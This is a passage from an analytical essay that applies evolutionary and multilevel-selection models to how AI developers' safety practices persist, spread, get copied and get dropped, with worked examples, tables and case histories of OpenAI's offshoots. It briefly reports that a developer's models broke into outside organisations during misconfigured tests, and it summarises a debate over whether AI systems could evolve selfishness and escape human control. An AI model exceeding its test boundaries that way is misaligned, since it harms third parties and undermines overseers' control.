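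A study of Japanese concrete producers, whose cartels are legal, supports him. Imahie, Nishida and colleagues (2026) took plants whose cartel had collapsed and compared their productivity before and after the collapse with that of plants elsewhere. Productivity rose after a collapse, most of all at plants that had been unproductive, and the improvement again came from within plants. Forming a cartel had no effect on productivity.

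These results support the sceptic's claim that managers respond faster than selection does. But they concern competition between firms, and multilevel selection also acts within firms. A plant's productivity could rise because its manager bought a better mixer, or because other crews copied one crew's successful methods. Economists record both as change within the plant, so selection among a firm's practices could be strong even if selection between firms is weak. None of these studies observed selection among practices.

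Backus's comparison would be worth repeating for AI developers. If competition changes safety by selection, certain kinds of developer should disappear while the survivors keep their existing practices, whereas if it works through managers' decisions, the survivors should change their practices.

### Growth and exit among AI developers

AI developers differ from concrete plants in how they get money and how they leave the market. Google and Meta can fund AI development from advertising revenue, so a poor model or a safety scandal doesn't threaten to close their AI divisions the way it might close a start-up. Independent developers have depended heavily on investors, who fund them for expected growth rather than past profits. Alchian's test of realised profit applies only weakly to these companies until investors lose patience.

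Exit is also hard to define. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders and part of its team, and Google hired Character.AI's founders. Each also licensed the smaller company's technology, and none of the three smaller companies closed at the time. If exit means closure, these cases show no selection, even though researchers moved from three small developers to three of the world's richest companies.

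The high cost of training models probably explains these deals better than safety does. Adept said its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money for its models. If the smaller companies had better or worse safety practices than their buyers, each deal removed a developer that used those practices, for reasons unrelated to their merits. Biologists would call this drift, a chance change in how common a trait is. Whether the practices disappeared also depends on what the hired staff did in their new jobs.

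Safety practices are harder to compare than revenue, but in December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published safety grades for six developers. Anthropic received a C, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a D+, Zhipu AI a D, xAI a D− and Meta an F. Older grades are more useful than recent ones for testing selection, because a developer's practices must come before the growth they are supposed to explain. A developer that has just raised billions can hire more safety researchers, so a later grade might reflect its success.

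Even so, only three of the six, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, can be compared, because the growth of Google and Meta mostly reflects advertising and Zhipu's main market is China. While such companies are private, their revenue figures often come from journalists' unnamed sources, which adds an error of unknown size.

Incidents may be a better test because they have a date, but their effect is still hard to measure, since a developer can lose customers through an incident and still grow. If its revenue had been rising by 10 percent a month and rises by only 7 percent a month for the six months afterwards, its revenue ends up 50 percent larger than before the incident but 15 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. An analyst must estimate the missing growth accurately, which is difficult in an industry where a single new model can change the trend. An incident also doesn't select between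 developers if it makes customers distrust them all equally.

### What a handful of developers can show

Suppose a researcher had reliable safety scores and growth rates for every developer. The usual test asks whether a correlation as large as the one observed would appear by chance less than 5 percent of the time. For n developers and a correlation r, it uses

t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)],

and compares t with a threshold that depends on n. With six developers, the correlation must exceed 0.81 in either direction. With ten it must exceed 0.63, and with only the three comparable developers above it would have to exceed 0.997.

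Real correlations of this kind are likely to be much smaller. In the study of four countries, productivity accounted for 14 to 19 percent of the variation in growth, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4. If safety practices mattered as much as that, a researcher would usually miss the effect:

| Developers | Correlation needed for significance | Approximate chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 |
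| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.81 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 47 | 0.29 | 80% |

Finding no significant correlation among six developers is therefore almost no evidence against selection. A significant correlation would also mislead, because it would be at least twice as large as the true one. A researcher who tried five measures of success, unrelated to each other and to safety, would have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one significant correlation.

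The Price equation also doesn't distinguish selection from chance. Suppose three of six equally large developers are careful, and each developer tosses a fair coin to determine whether it doubles in size this year or stays the same, so care has no effect on growth. The careful developers' share of the industry still changes in 69 percent of cases, and in 22 percent it moves by ten percentage points or more. Each change would appear in the equation as selection between developers. With fifty careful and fifty careless developers, a change of ten points would almost never happen.

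A long record of success can be due to chance. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. (The exact average is nearer 80 if they play every day of the year.) Someone who saw only these players might credit them with skill. A few AI developers have likewise survived from a larger number of attempts, and we would need to know about the failures before attributing their survival to their practices.

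Other differences between developers can produce a correlation between safety and growth, even with plenty of data. The most obvious is model quality, since talented researchers may build better models and also insist on more testing. If model quality had a correlation of 0.7 with safety scores and 0.8 with growth, safety and growth would have a correlation of 0.56 even if safety contributed nothing to growth. The standard remedy is to compare developers whose models are equally good, but with six developers, adjusting for quality raises the correlation required for statistical significance from 0.81 to 0.88. Adjusting for capital and access to chips as well would leave hardly any information.

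Researchers cannot create more frontier developers, but they could test the steps of the mechanism separately. Developers have many business customers, some of whom buy from several developers at once. A study could follow how these customers divide their spending before and after one developer has an incident. It could then compare customers that depend heavily on safety, such as hospitals, with those that don't. This would show whether safety affects demand, but not whether demand then changes which developers survive, or whether a developer that lost its hospital customers would simply change its practices.

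## How safety practices are kept, copied and dropped

Suppose hospitals do shift their spending to a careful developer and its staff doubles. At least half of the staff are now new. If they bring habits from their previous employers and those habits prevail, the developer has grown but the industry tests its models no more carefully than before. Selection therefore needs inheritance, the third of Lewontin's conditions.

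Staff keep a practice when they continue it without anyone deciding again whether to do so. They copy a practice when they adopt it from another organisation. Managers revise a practice when they change it because they expect a better result. Copying and revision overlap, since managers usually decide what to copy, but they affect selection differently because copying makes two developers more alike, while revision can also make them less alike.

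### What carries a practice from year to year

The best-known account of inheritance in firms is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They compared genes to a firm's routines, the regular ways of working that staff repeat without much thought. A firm keeps a routine mainly by carrying it out. People who test every model before release learn whom to ask for computing time, which results to distrust and who can stop a launch, and they write down little of this. If they skip three releases, they may no longer be able to run the test well, even with the instructions on file. In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms also search for better routines when profits are poor, so the theory combines inheritance with deliberate change.

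Routines depend on training new staff, especially at a developer that is growing fast. If headcount grows by 50 percent a year and a fifth of the remaining original staff leave each year, the original staff make up only 15 percent of the workforce after three years. Market success therefore makes routines harder to pass on, because the fastest-growing developers have the most newcomers to train.

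Written policies don't depend on anyone's memory, but staff can ignore them and managers can quickly rewrite them. Legal form is harder to change. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, and a trust whose members own no shares helps to choose its board. This structure determines who makes decisions about safety, but not what they decide. Boudry (2025) recalls in *The Selfish Machine* that OpenAI began as a non-profit with no need to earn a return, then sidelined its non-profit arm and joined the race. "Sidelined" is slightly too strong, since the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but the legal form didn't keep OpenAI out of the race.

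Rapid change is compatible with inheritance, which, as Hendrycks points out for AI systems, only requires each version to resemble the one just before it. Likewise, a developer could rewrite its testing policy every quarter and still carry most of it over each time.

### One year on a 100-point scale

On a hypothetical scale, a developer that takes every known precaution scores 100. One developer scores 60 and another of the same size scores 40. During the year, the more careful developer grows faster, reaching 60 percent of the industry. Turnover then moves each developer's score halfway back to the original average of 50, because both hire from the same pool of people with average habits. Finally, managers at both developers shorten their testing, which lowers each score by 4 points.

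| Stage | Careful developer | Careless developer | Average weighted by size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the year | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| After the careful developer has grown | 60 | 40 | 52 |
| After staff turnover | 55 | 45 | 51 |
| After managers revise the practice | 51 | 41 | 47 |

Selection between developers adds 2 points, of which the industry retains half. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring. Deliberate revision then takes away 4, so the average changes by

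0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3.

The average fell from 50 to 47 even though the careful developer outgrew its rival, so the fall alone doesn't show that the market favored the less careful developer. Better retention would have helped only a little, because the average would still have fallen by 2 if both developers had kept their habits perfectly.

Poor retention also weakens selection in later years because it shrinks the gap between the developers, here from 20 points to 10. If each point of safety brings the same growth advantage as before, selection adds only about half a point in the second year.

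Hendrycks takes a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires successors to retain variation "without developmental bias", meaning without a general drift in one direction. The managers' cut of 4 points is such a drift. The Price equation can still include it in the transmission term, but selection doesn't explain it.

### Copying between rivals

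Copying can change the average much faster than selection can, but it leaves selection with less to work on. With the same two developers, still equal in size and without turnover or revision, the possibilities include:

| What the developers copy | Scores afterwards | Average | What selection adds in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 and 40 | 50 | 2 |
| Each adopts some of the other's practices | 55 and 45 | 50 | 0.5 |
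| The careless developer copies the careful one | 60 and 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The careful developer copies the careless one | 40 and 40 | 40 | 0 |

Selection depends on the variance between developers, so halving the gap between them cuts its effect to a quarter. In the public goods game, 80 percent of developer A's teams and 20 percent of developer B's were careful. If copying brings those shares to 65 and 35 percent, F falls from 0.36 to 0.09 and bF from 1.08 to 0.27. Care then no longer spreads, because bF is less than the 1 that a team gives up by being careful.

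Copying also means that a practice's survival doesn't depend on its inventor's. Once every rival has adopted a good test for dangerous capabilities, the test survives even if the developer that designed it goes bankrupt. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about AI systems in *The Selfish Machine?*. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, individuals inherit traits only from their parents, so descent forms a branching tree. Companies constantly borrow from each other, especially when some of them publish their models, which tangles the branches so much that natural selection "loses traction".

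Copying can itself be a form of selection, however, if developers imitate a rival because it is successful. The careless developer might adopt its rival's tests after watching the rival win the hospitals' business. The practice would then have spread through its effect on success, even if nobody had gone bankrupt. If the developer copies the tests only because everyone else seems to have them, their effect on success plays no part. Sociologists call this kind of copying institutional isomorphism. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by counting how many developers use a practice. They would need to know why managers copied it.

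### Rules in online communities

In *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) applied the Price equation to organisations that borrow rules from each other. They studied servers for Minecraft, a video game in which players build and trade together. A server's administrators set many of its rules by installing plugins, programs that can, for example, give them more control over players or protect private property.

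The researchers queried 370,000 servers every two hours from November 2014 to November 2016. They excluded those that were offline throughout, lasted less than a month or didn't report their rules in full, which left 14,859 (13,859 in their description of the model). For each of four types of rule, they calculated its share of a server's rules and averaged the shares across servers, weighted by number of players. They wrote the change in this average as

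Δm = β Var(z) + E(δ).

Here z is a server's share of that type of rule, and β measures how closely growth in players goes with it. E(δ) covers every other change, whether administrators forgot a rule, copied one blindly or revised their rules on purpose. The researchers estimated β and E(δ) from 23 points in time:

| Type of rule | Selection (β) | All other changes, E(δ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrators' control over players | +0.117 (p < 0.001) | −3.602 (p < 0.01) |
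| Information from administrators to players | +0.147 (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
| Communication among players | Not significant | Not significant |
| Property and trade | Not significant | Not significant |

Administrative rules were associated with growth, but administrators tended to reduce these rules' share for other reasons. As in the 100-point example, selection and revision had opposite effects. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. A rule's average share can't fall by more than 1, so a figure of −3.602 must be on some other scale.

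The study doesn't establish that administrative rules cause growth. Zhong and his co-authors acknowledge that a growing server may need more rules. Their method also assumes that a rule has the same effect on growth throughout the two years. They excluded about 70,000 servers that closed within a month. Those servers were among the clearest failures, and differences in survival are one of the two ways they expect selection to work.

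The researchers also calculated which mix of rules would make each type spread fastest when good and bad periods alternate. For administrative rules, the best mix was administrative rules alone. For information rules, it was about 70 percent information rules and 30 percent other rules, because the others help a server through periods when information rules do little good. The researchers compare this to storing food, which seems useless during the summer. Similarly, managers would probably drop a developer's plan for responding to a serious accident if they judged it by its effect on growth in quiet years.

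The published version, *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, describes change as slower when communities differ less, as in the copying example. But the researchers studied thousands of communities with a median lifespan of nine weeks, so nobody could repeat this analysis on a few long-lived frontier developers. The study also treats each server as a single unit, so it measures selection at only one level.

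### A test that separates the accounts

The externality account and inheritance predict different responses to a change in incentives. Suppose a new liability rule makes a safety score of 60 best for any developer's own interests, where 40 was best before. On the simplest externality model, every developer moves to 60 at once. If developers inherit their practices, each might close only half of the remaining distance every year:

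| | Before the rule | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer with a careless past | 40 | 50 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Developer with a careful past | 70 | 65 | 62.5 | 61.25 |

The two developers face the same current incentives, so it is their history that explains why they still differ by 15 points after one year and by nearly 4 after three.

A delay alone doesn't show inheritance, because many economic models include the cost of making a change and so also predict delays. A developer that wants more testing, for example, has to hire testers, which takes months. Practices that a developer could stop immediately are better evidence. If the reason for an expensive test disappears but staff keep running it for years, and longest where it is most embedded in their work, the cost of change is a poor explanation. Reputation might still explain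 it, since customers may punish a developer for dropping a practice they would never have asked for.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

The best-documented practice to test is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it will put in place when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published a framework and xAI a draft that February.

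The later frameworks largely share the design of the first, which suggests copying. But the Seoul promise gave many developers the same deadline, so a common incentive could explain much of the timing. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework. A developer that still has one may be keeping it to comply with the law, so the framework's persistence is no longer good evidence of inheritance.

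The early adopters also made some of their commitments conditional on their rivals' behaviour. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In April 2025 OpenAI announced it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. In the February 2025 version of its policy, Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and made some of its own measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

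These clauses resemble a strategy in Han and colleagues' race model, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. Participants in the race experiment also tended to play unsafe after a rival had done so. The clauses fit the externality account well, since a precaution achieves less for the public if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. They also limit what selection could do, because if careful developers lower their safeguards whenever a careless rival gets ahead, the difference between them disappears before the rival can outgrow them.

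Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Incentives can explain both why the pledge lasted 29 months under intense competition and why Anthropic then dropped it, so its survival need not be a sign of inheritance. A promise to pause places little burden on a developer until a pause is due. As models became more capable, Anthropic was more likely to have to honour the pledge, so its incentive to drop it grew.

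Managers revised the policy openly, so the change belongs with the 4 points of deliberate revision in the example, not with the gradual loss through turnover. The new condition depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Relative position matters in both the selection account and Robert Frank's version of the externality account, so the wording doesn't favour either.

Anthropic has since paused some of its work without the pledge. In August 2026, after its models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This pause was much narrower than the one in the old policy. The episode suggests that a developer can stop dangerous work without an inherited rule if an incident makes continuing harmful enough to its own interests.

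Developers also copy stricter practices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would assess the company's work from within. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. If customers or governments reward a developer for admitting evaluators, matching the commitment removes Anthropic's advantage. It also removes the disadvantage of being the only one to bear the burden. The two developers would then no longer differ in this practice, so selection between them could not act on it.

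Both promises are only weeks old, so they don't show how long either developer will keep evaluators. A more informative case would be one developer sending its evaluators away. If the other did the same within weeks, its practice would depend on its rival's. If it kept its evaluators for years with nothing to gain, inheritance would be a better explanation.

### Whether deliberate change is natural selection

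Managers made most of these changes deliberately, and writers on AI disagree about whether deliberate choices can be natural selection. Hendrycks finds little use in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He argues that people who select AI systems must keep up with competitors, so they choose what competition rewards instead of what they would ideally want. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection. If we extend his argument to safety practices, a manager who shortens testing to keep up with a rival is only doing what competition requires.

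Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but greatly affects which traits result. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders removed aggressive animals. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, and then a narrow one, limited to blind selection, to conclude that the systems will become selfish. They compare AI development to domestication, because people still control which systems get built and released.

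Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as they acknowledge. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The externality account explains why this is likely when the people doing the selecting benefit from a dangerous trait and others bear most of the harm. For example, a breeder who sells guard dogs earns money from their aggression, but other people suffer the injuries. Managers who bear only 5 percent of the harm from a practice are in a similar position, however much foresight they have.

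Boudry and Friederich offer aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competitive industries can become safer. Passengers want safe flights, and security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. In both industries, customers or governments penalised companies for unsafe practices. These examples show that selection by people can favour safety, but they are less reassuring about AI risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

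*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The paper is about AI systems that could themselves evolve, but the distinction also fits developers' practices. Within a developer, managers act as breeders when they decide which team's checklist becomes standard. Selection between developers is more like an ecosystem, because customers, investors and regulators all influence which developers grow but none of them controls the outcome. A practice that managers chose carefully can still disappear if their company fails.

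According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Safety practices already change in both ways. A developer that learns from an accident in March can teach the lesson to recruits in April. Practices can therefore improve quickly, but for the same reason their improvement is weak evidence of selection between developers.

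In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thinks the danger is further off than Müller and his co-authors suggest. He reports in *What Does AI Want?* that their journal has since published his criticism with a short reply from them. The dispute is about how soon AI systems might escape human control. Control of developers' practices is a separate matter, because companies can compete destructively even while people make every decision.

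Hendrycks's broad definition would make it harder to show that multilevel selection adds anything. If every decision made under competitive pressure counts as natural selection, so does the managers' 4-point cut in the example. But an economist would predict the same cut from the managers' incentives. Researchers could look for a difference between the two explanations only under the narrower definition, which separates the growth of careful developers from decisions to change a practice.

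## What happens to safety practices when a developer splits

In the example of developers A and B, careful teams dwindled because nothing renewed the difference between the two developers. A split can renew it if careful staff leave together and found their own developer. Anthropic began roughly this way in 2021, after a group of senior staff left OpenAI. Most race models take the number of developers as given, so splits are one of the likelier cases where multilevel selection would predict something those models don't.

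### Groups that split when they are full

The best-known model of fission is by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, who published it in 2006. The population consists of m groups with at most n members each, and every member is either a cooperator or a defector. A cooperator pays c to provide a benefit of b, which the other members of its group share. The model repeats three steps:

1. One member of the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring joins the same group.
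2. If this makes the group too large, a random member of the group usually dies.
3. Occasionally, with probability q, the group splits in two instead. A random group then disappears, so the number of groups stays at m.

No step rewards groups for being cooperative. Groups of cooperators split more often only because their members reproduce faster.

Suppose one cooperator appears in a population of defectors. Because splits are rare, its descendants will almost always have died out or taken over the whole group before the group splits. Inside the group the cooperator earns c + b/(n − 1) less than a defector, since it pays the cost and gets no share of its own benefit. If its descendants take over anyway, each member of the group earns b − c more than members of the other m − 1 groups. When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, the cooperator is more likely to take over the population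 than chance alone would make it if

(b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b.

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). With many groups, it is close to the simpler condition for which the model is known, b/c > 1 + n/m:

| Groups (m) | Members per group (n) | Required b/c, simple condition | Required b/c, exact condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 11 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 4.3 |
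| 5 | 1,000 | 201 | 334 |

Cooperation therefore does poorly with a few large groups, and with only two groups no benefit is large enough to support it. The result depends heavily on what counts as a member. A developer with 1,000 staff in ten teams belongs in the last row if individuals pick up safety habits from each other, but in the row above if whole teams do.

Movement between groups makes cooperation harder still. If each offspring has a probability λ of joining another group, the simple condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q. When a move is fifty times as likely as a split, the required b/c rises by 50. AI researchers change employers far more often than developers split.

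Real developers also break the model's assumptions. They can grow from a hundred staff to several thousand without splitting, and they grow by hiring people who already have their own habits. No developer has to close when another opens. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) presents a variant of the model in which a group's fitness depends directly on its share of cooperators, but no one has shown that careless AI developers are more likely to go out of business.

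In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a group's members are nearly always all cooperators or all defectors by the time it splits, so both halves are copies of the original. Splitting therefore multiplies successful groups without creating new differences between groups. The most important difference from the model is that a developer with both careful and careless teams can split into two developers that are unlike each other.

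### Whether fission needs its own theory

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection was the right interpretation of their result. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) replied in *Group selection and kin selection* by deriving the same inequality from kin selection theory. Because splits and moves are rare, all members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time the group splits, and their relatedness is therefore 1, the highest possible value. Groups compete only with other groups for a place in the population, so a cooperator doesn't strengthen its own competitors by helping its relatives.

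Lehmann and colleagues also built a second model, in which all adults reproduce at once and then die, and every group splits each generation. The condition for cooperation was almost the same, with the average number of migrants per group replacing λ/q. They concluded that calling this a separate mechanism "will only bring confusion".

Their reply is convincing about biology, but fission still matters. Both derivations rely on the life cycle that Traulsen and Nowak assumed, including the number of groups, how often they split and the removal of a random group, so anyone who renames the process still needs those facts.

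Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli (2012) raise a different problem in *Hamilton's Rule in Multi-level Selection Models*. A rule about costs and benefits today may not predict what happens after the next few splits. In their model, groups of various sizes split and die out while their members reproduce and die. They derive inequalities similar to Hamilton's rule that correctly give the direction of change at any moment. But the favoured type can switch repeatedly between cooperators and defectors, because events at both the group and individual levels keep changing how much cooperators live among other cooperators. Once the population settles down, the inequalities become equalities and neither type is favoured.

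Such a population can settle into a stable mixture of groups that differ in size, age and cooperation, as it often does in Simon (2010), *A dynamical model of two-level selection*. If AI developers behaved similarly, careful and careless ones could coexist indefinitely.

Simon and his co-authors therefore want models to track the founding and closure of groups explicitly. In *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017) add that combining births and deaths into a single measure of fitness loses information. An industry gains one developer a year whether it has ten foundings and nine closures or one founding and no closures, but practices can change much more in the first case.

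### A split by conviction

Suppose a developer has 100 teams, 40 of them careful. After a dispute about testing, 20 teams leave to found a new developer, and 18 of them are careful.

| | Teams | Careful teams | Careful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the split | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| New developer | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Old developer after the split | 80 | 22 | 27.5% |
| Both after the split | 100 | 40 | 40% |

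No team has changed its habits, so the average is still 40 percent, but F, the between-group share of variance, has risen from 0 to 0.26. Nearly all of the difference between the two developers comes from which teams chose to leave. If 20 teams had left at random, F would have risen to only 0.01 on average, and the chance that 18 or more of them would have been careful is less than one in a million.

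The growth rule from the public goods game, again with a cost of 1 for each careful team, shows what this does to selection:

| Benefit (b) | Careful share after a year, no split | Careful share after a year, with the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 37.8% | 39.5% |
| 5 | 37.9% | 40.6% |

The split slows the decline of careful work in the first case and reverses it in the second, because bF exceeds the cost only if b is above 3.84.

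Multilevel selection therefore predicts a more careful offshoot and a less careful parent. It doesn't predict a safer industry, which depends on how fast each developer grows and on whether new teams adopt its habits. Some possible outcomes a few years later are:

| What happens after the split | New developer | Old developer | Average | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both double in size and keep their habits | 40 teams, 90% careful | 160 teams, 27.5% careful | 40% | 0.26 |
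| Both reach 200 teams and keep their habits | 200 teams, 90% careful | 200 teams, 27.5% careful | 59% | 0.40 |
| Both reach 200 teams, but only 40% of the added teams are careful | 200 teams, 45% careful | 200 teams, 35% careful | 40% | 0.01 |
| The new developer fails and its staff leave the industry | None | 80 teams, 27.5% careful | 27.5% | 0 |

The new developer is equally successful in the second and third rows. Its success raises the average by 19 points if added teams adopt its habits, but doesn't change the average if they arrive with average habits and keep them.

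Danger can also increase while the average stays the same. If the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, the risk rises immediately after the split, because the share of the old developer's teams that are careful falls from 40 percent to 27.5 percent.

F has a similar limitation. *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation* (van Veelen, 2009) proves that Hamilton's rule gives the right direction of selection when the benefits of cooperation add up, and gives an example in which the rule fails because they don't. Suppose records of failures are useful only if at least 80 percent of a developer's teams contribute to them. The new developer passes that threshold, so a practice that was useless before the split now works. But two equally large developers with careful shares of 65 and 15 percent would also have an average of 40 percent and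 an F of 0.26, and neither would benefit. A later comment, *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020), argues more generally that not all group selection is kin selection.

Some practices also need several kinds of staff. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* is about groups that split into a parent and one or more offspring groups. Selection in such groups favours ways of splitting that keep cooperating species together. Similarly, an AI developer's evaluators might be much less effective if they left without the engineers who built their testing tools.

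### When groups split again and again

A single split raises F, but turnover can soon lower it again. Repeated splits might keep renewing the differences. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated repeated splits with 1,000 groups of about 100 members, arranged in a ring. Within each group, less cooperative members reproduce faster. The groups also play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, in which cooperating harms a group and benefits its neighbours. Cooperation is therefore at a disadvantage at both levels, like a safety practice that costs one developer money and helps its rivals.

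In the simulations, when a group split, one half stayed where it was and the other replaced a neighbouring group. Cooperation generally reached a higher level when splits were more random, which made the two halves differ more. But when the groups with the highest payoffs tended to split and replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared even if the halves differed greatly. Cooperation could survive if the splitting groups instead replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff.

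Akdeniz and van Veelen found that local competition makes cooperation harder to sustain, whereas in the newer model local selection is essential to cooperation. The models differ in who benefits from a group's cooperation. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, it makes the group itself more likely to reproduce, while in the newer model it helps the group's neighbours, so cooperative groups do well only when they are next to each other.

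The simulations suggest that splits protect a costly practice only if the new groups displace the right competitors. A careful offshoot of an AI developer usually joins the industry without displacing anyone, at least at first. The simulations also included 1,000 groups, whereas splits among a handful of developers are too rare to steadily renew the differences between them.

### The economist's explanation

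An economist can predict a careful offshoot from people's preferences. Researchers differ in how much pay or influence they would give up to work somewhere that tests its models thoroughly, and those who would give up the most are the first to leave. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave, an organisation loses those who would have pressed hardest for improvement. In the example, the parent goes from 40 careful teams out of 100 to 22 out of 80, so those teams are less likely to win an argument about testing. Economics and multilevel selection therefore both predict a less careful parent.

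Economists have also studied what new firms inherit. Steven Klepper traced the founders of early American car makers and found that firms started by former employees of the leading car makers tended to outlast other newcomers. He and Sally Sleeper found that spin-offs in the laser industry often began with products similar to those of their founders' previous employers. In Klepper's model with Peter Thompson, employees leave when they disagree strongly enough with their managers about what the firm should do. Together, these studies give economics something close to a theory of fission with inheritance.

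They don't measure safety practices, however, and their evidence may not show inheritance, because leading firms may attract talented people who would have founded successful companies wherever they had worked.

Klepper's spin-offs mostly resembled their parents, while the new developer in the example differs sharply from its own. Both patterns can occur in the same split. Staff who leave over testing keep the practices and knowledge that weren't in dispute, including how to train powerful models. This adds a capable competitor to the industry, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model the danger generally grows with the number of teams. A split by conviction could therefore increase the danger even if the offshoot stays careful.

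If the offshoot is careful only because careful people choose to work there (sorting), it should become less careful when it has to recruit more widely. If it passes its practices on to recruits (inheritance), those with average habits should become more careful after they arrive, and the practices should outlast the founders. Researchers could test this by checking whether staff who changed developers for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a partner's new job in another city, also changed their habits.

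### OpenAI and two of its offshoots

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. OpenAI said at the time that they would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since said that the group wanted to build larger models but also thought that making them safe required additional work. He has also said that it is more productive to pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else's. These statements fit a split in which people divided by conviction, although Anthropic markets itself on safety and so benefits from that account. Nobody has published a comparison of the safety practices of those who left and those who stayed.

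Anthropic's early conduct also fits the prediction. The company had a version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, partly, it says, to avoid speeding up a race. Anthropic also had a safety framework before OpenAI did and got a better grade from the Future of Life Institute, although it has since dropped its pledge to pause training.

The prediction that the parent company becomes less careful fits the evidence less well, at least at first. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years after the split and still gave its testers six months to test it. If the loss of careful staff in 2020 contributed, alongside competition, to the much shorter tests of 2025, its effect took years to appear.

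There is better evidence that the split intensified the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT in late 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's work on its chatbot hastened ChatGPT's release, even though Anthropic was holding back its own product.

Safe Superintelligence, a later offshoot, is harder to assess. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024. They announced that it would work only on safe superintelligence and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. The announcement states their aims for the company but doesn't show that they left OpenAI over safety. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but when he left in May 2024 he wrote that he was confident OpenAI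 would build safe and beneficial AI.

Safe Superintelligence released no product in its first year, so its pre-release testing can't be compared with OpenAI's. It had about ten employees in September 2024, so it barely affected an industry average weighted by staff, although it would count as much as OpenAI in an unweighted average across developers.

Within days of the departure of Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI disbanded the team they had led, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. These events fit the prediction that a split leaves the parent less careful better than those of 2020 do. But Leike went to Anthropic, which already existed. Careful staff can make one developer less careful and another more careful by changing employers, without founding a new developer. An economist can explain this with only the sorting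 of staff among employers.

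## Several stable safety norms, and what policy can change

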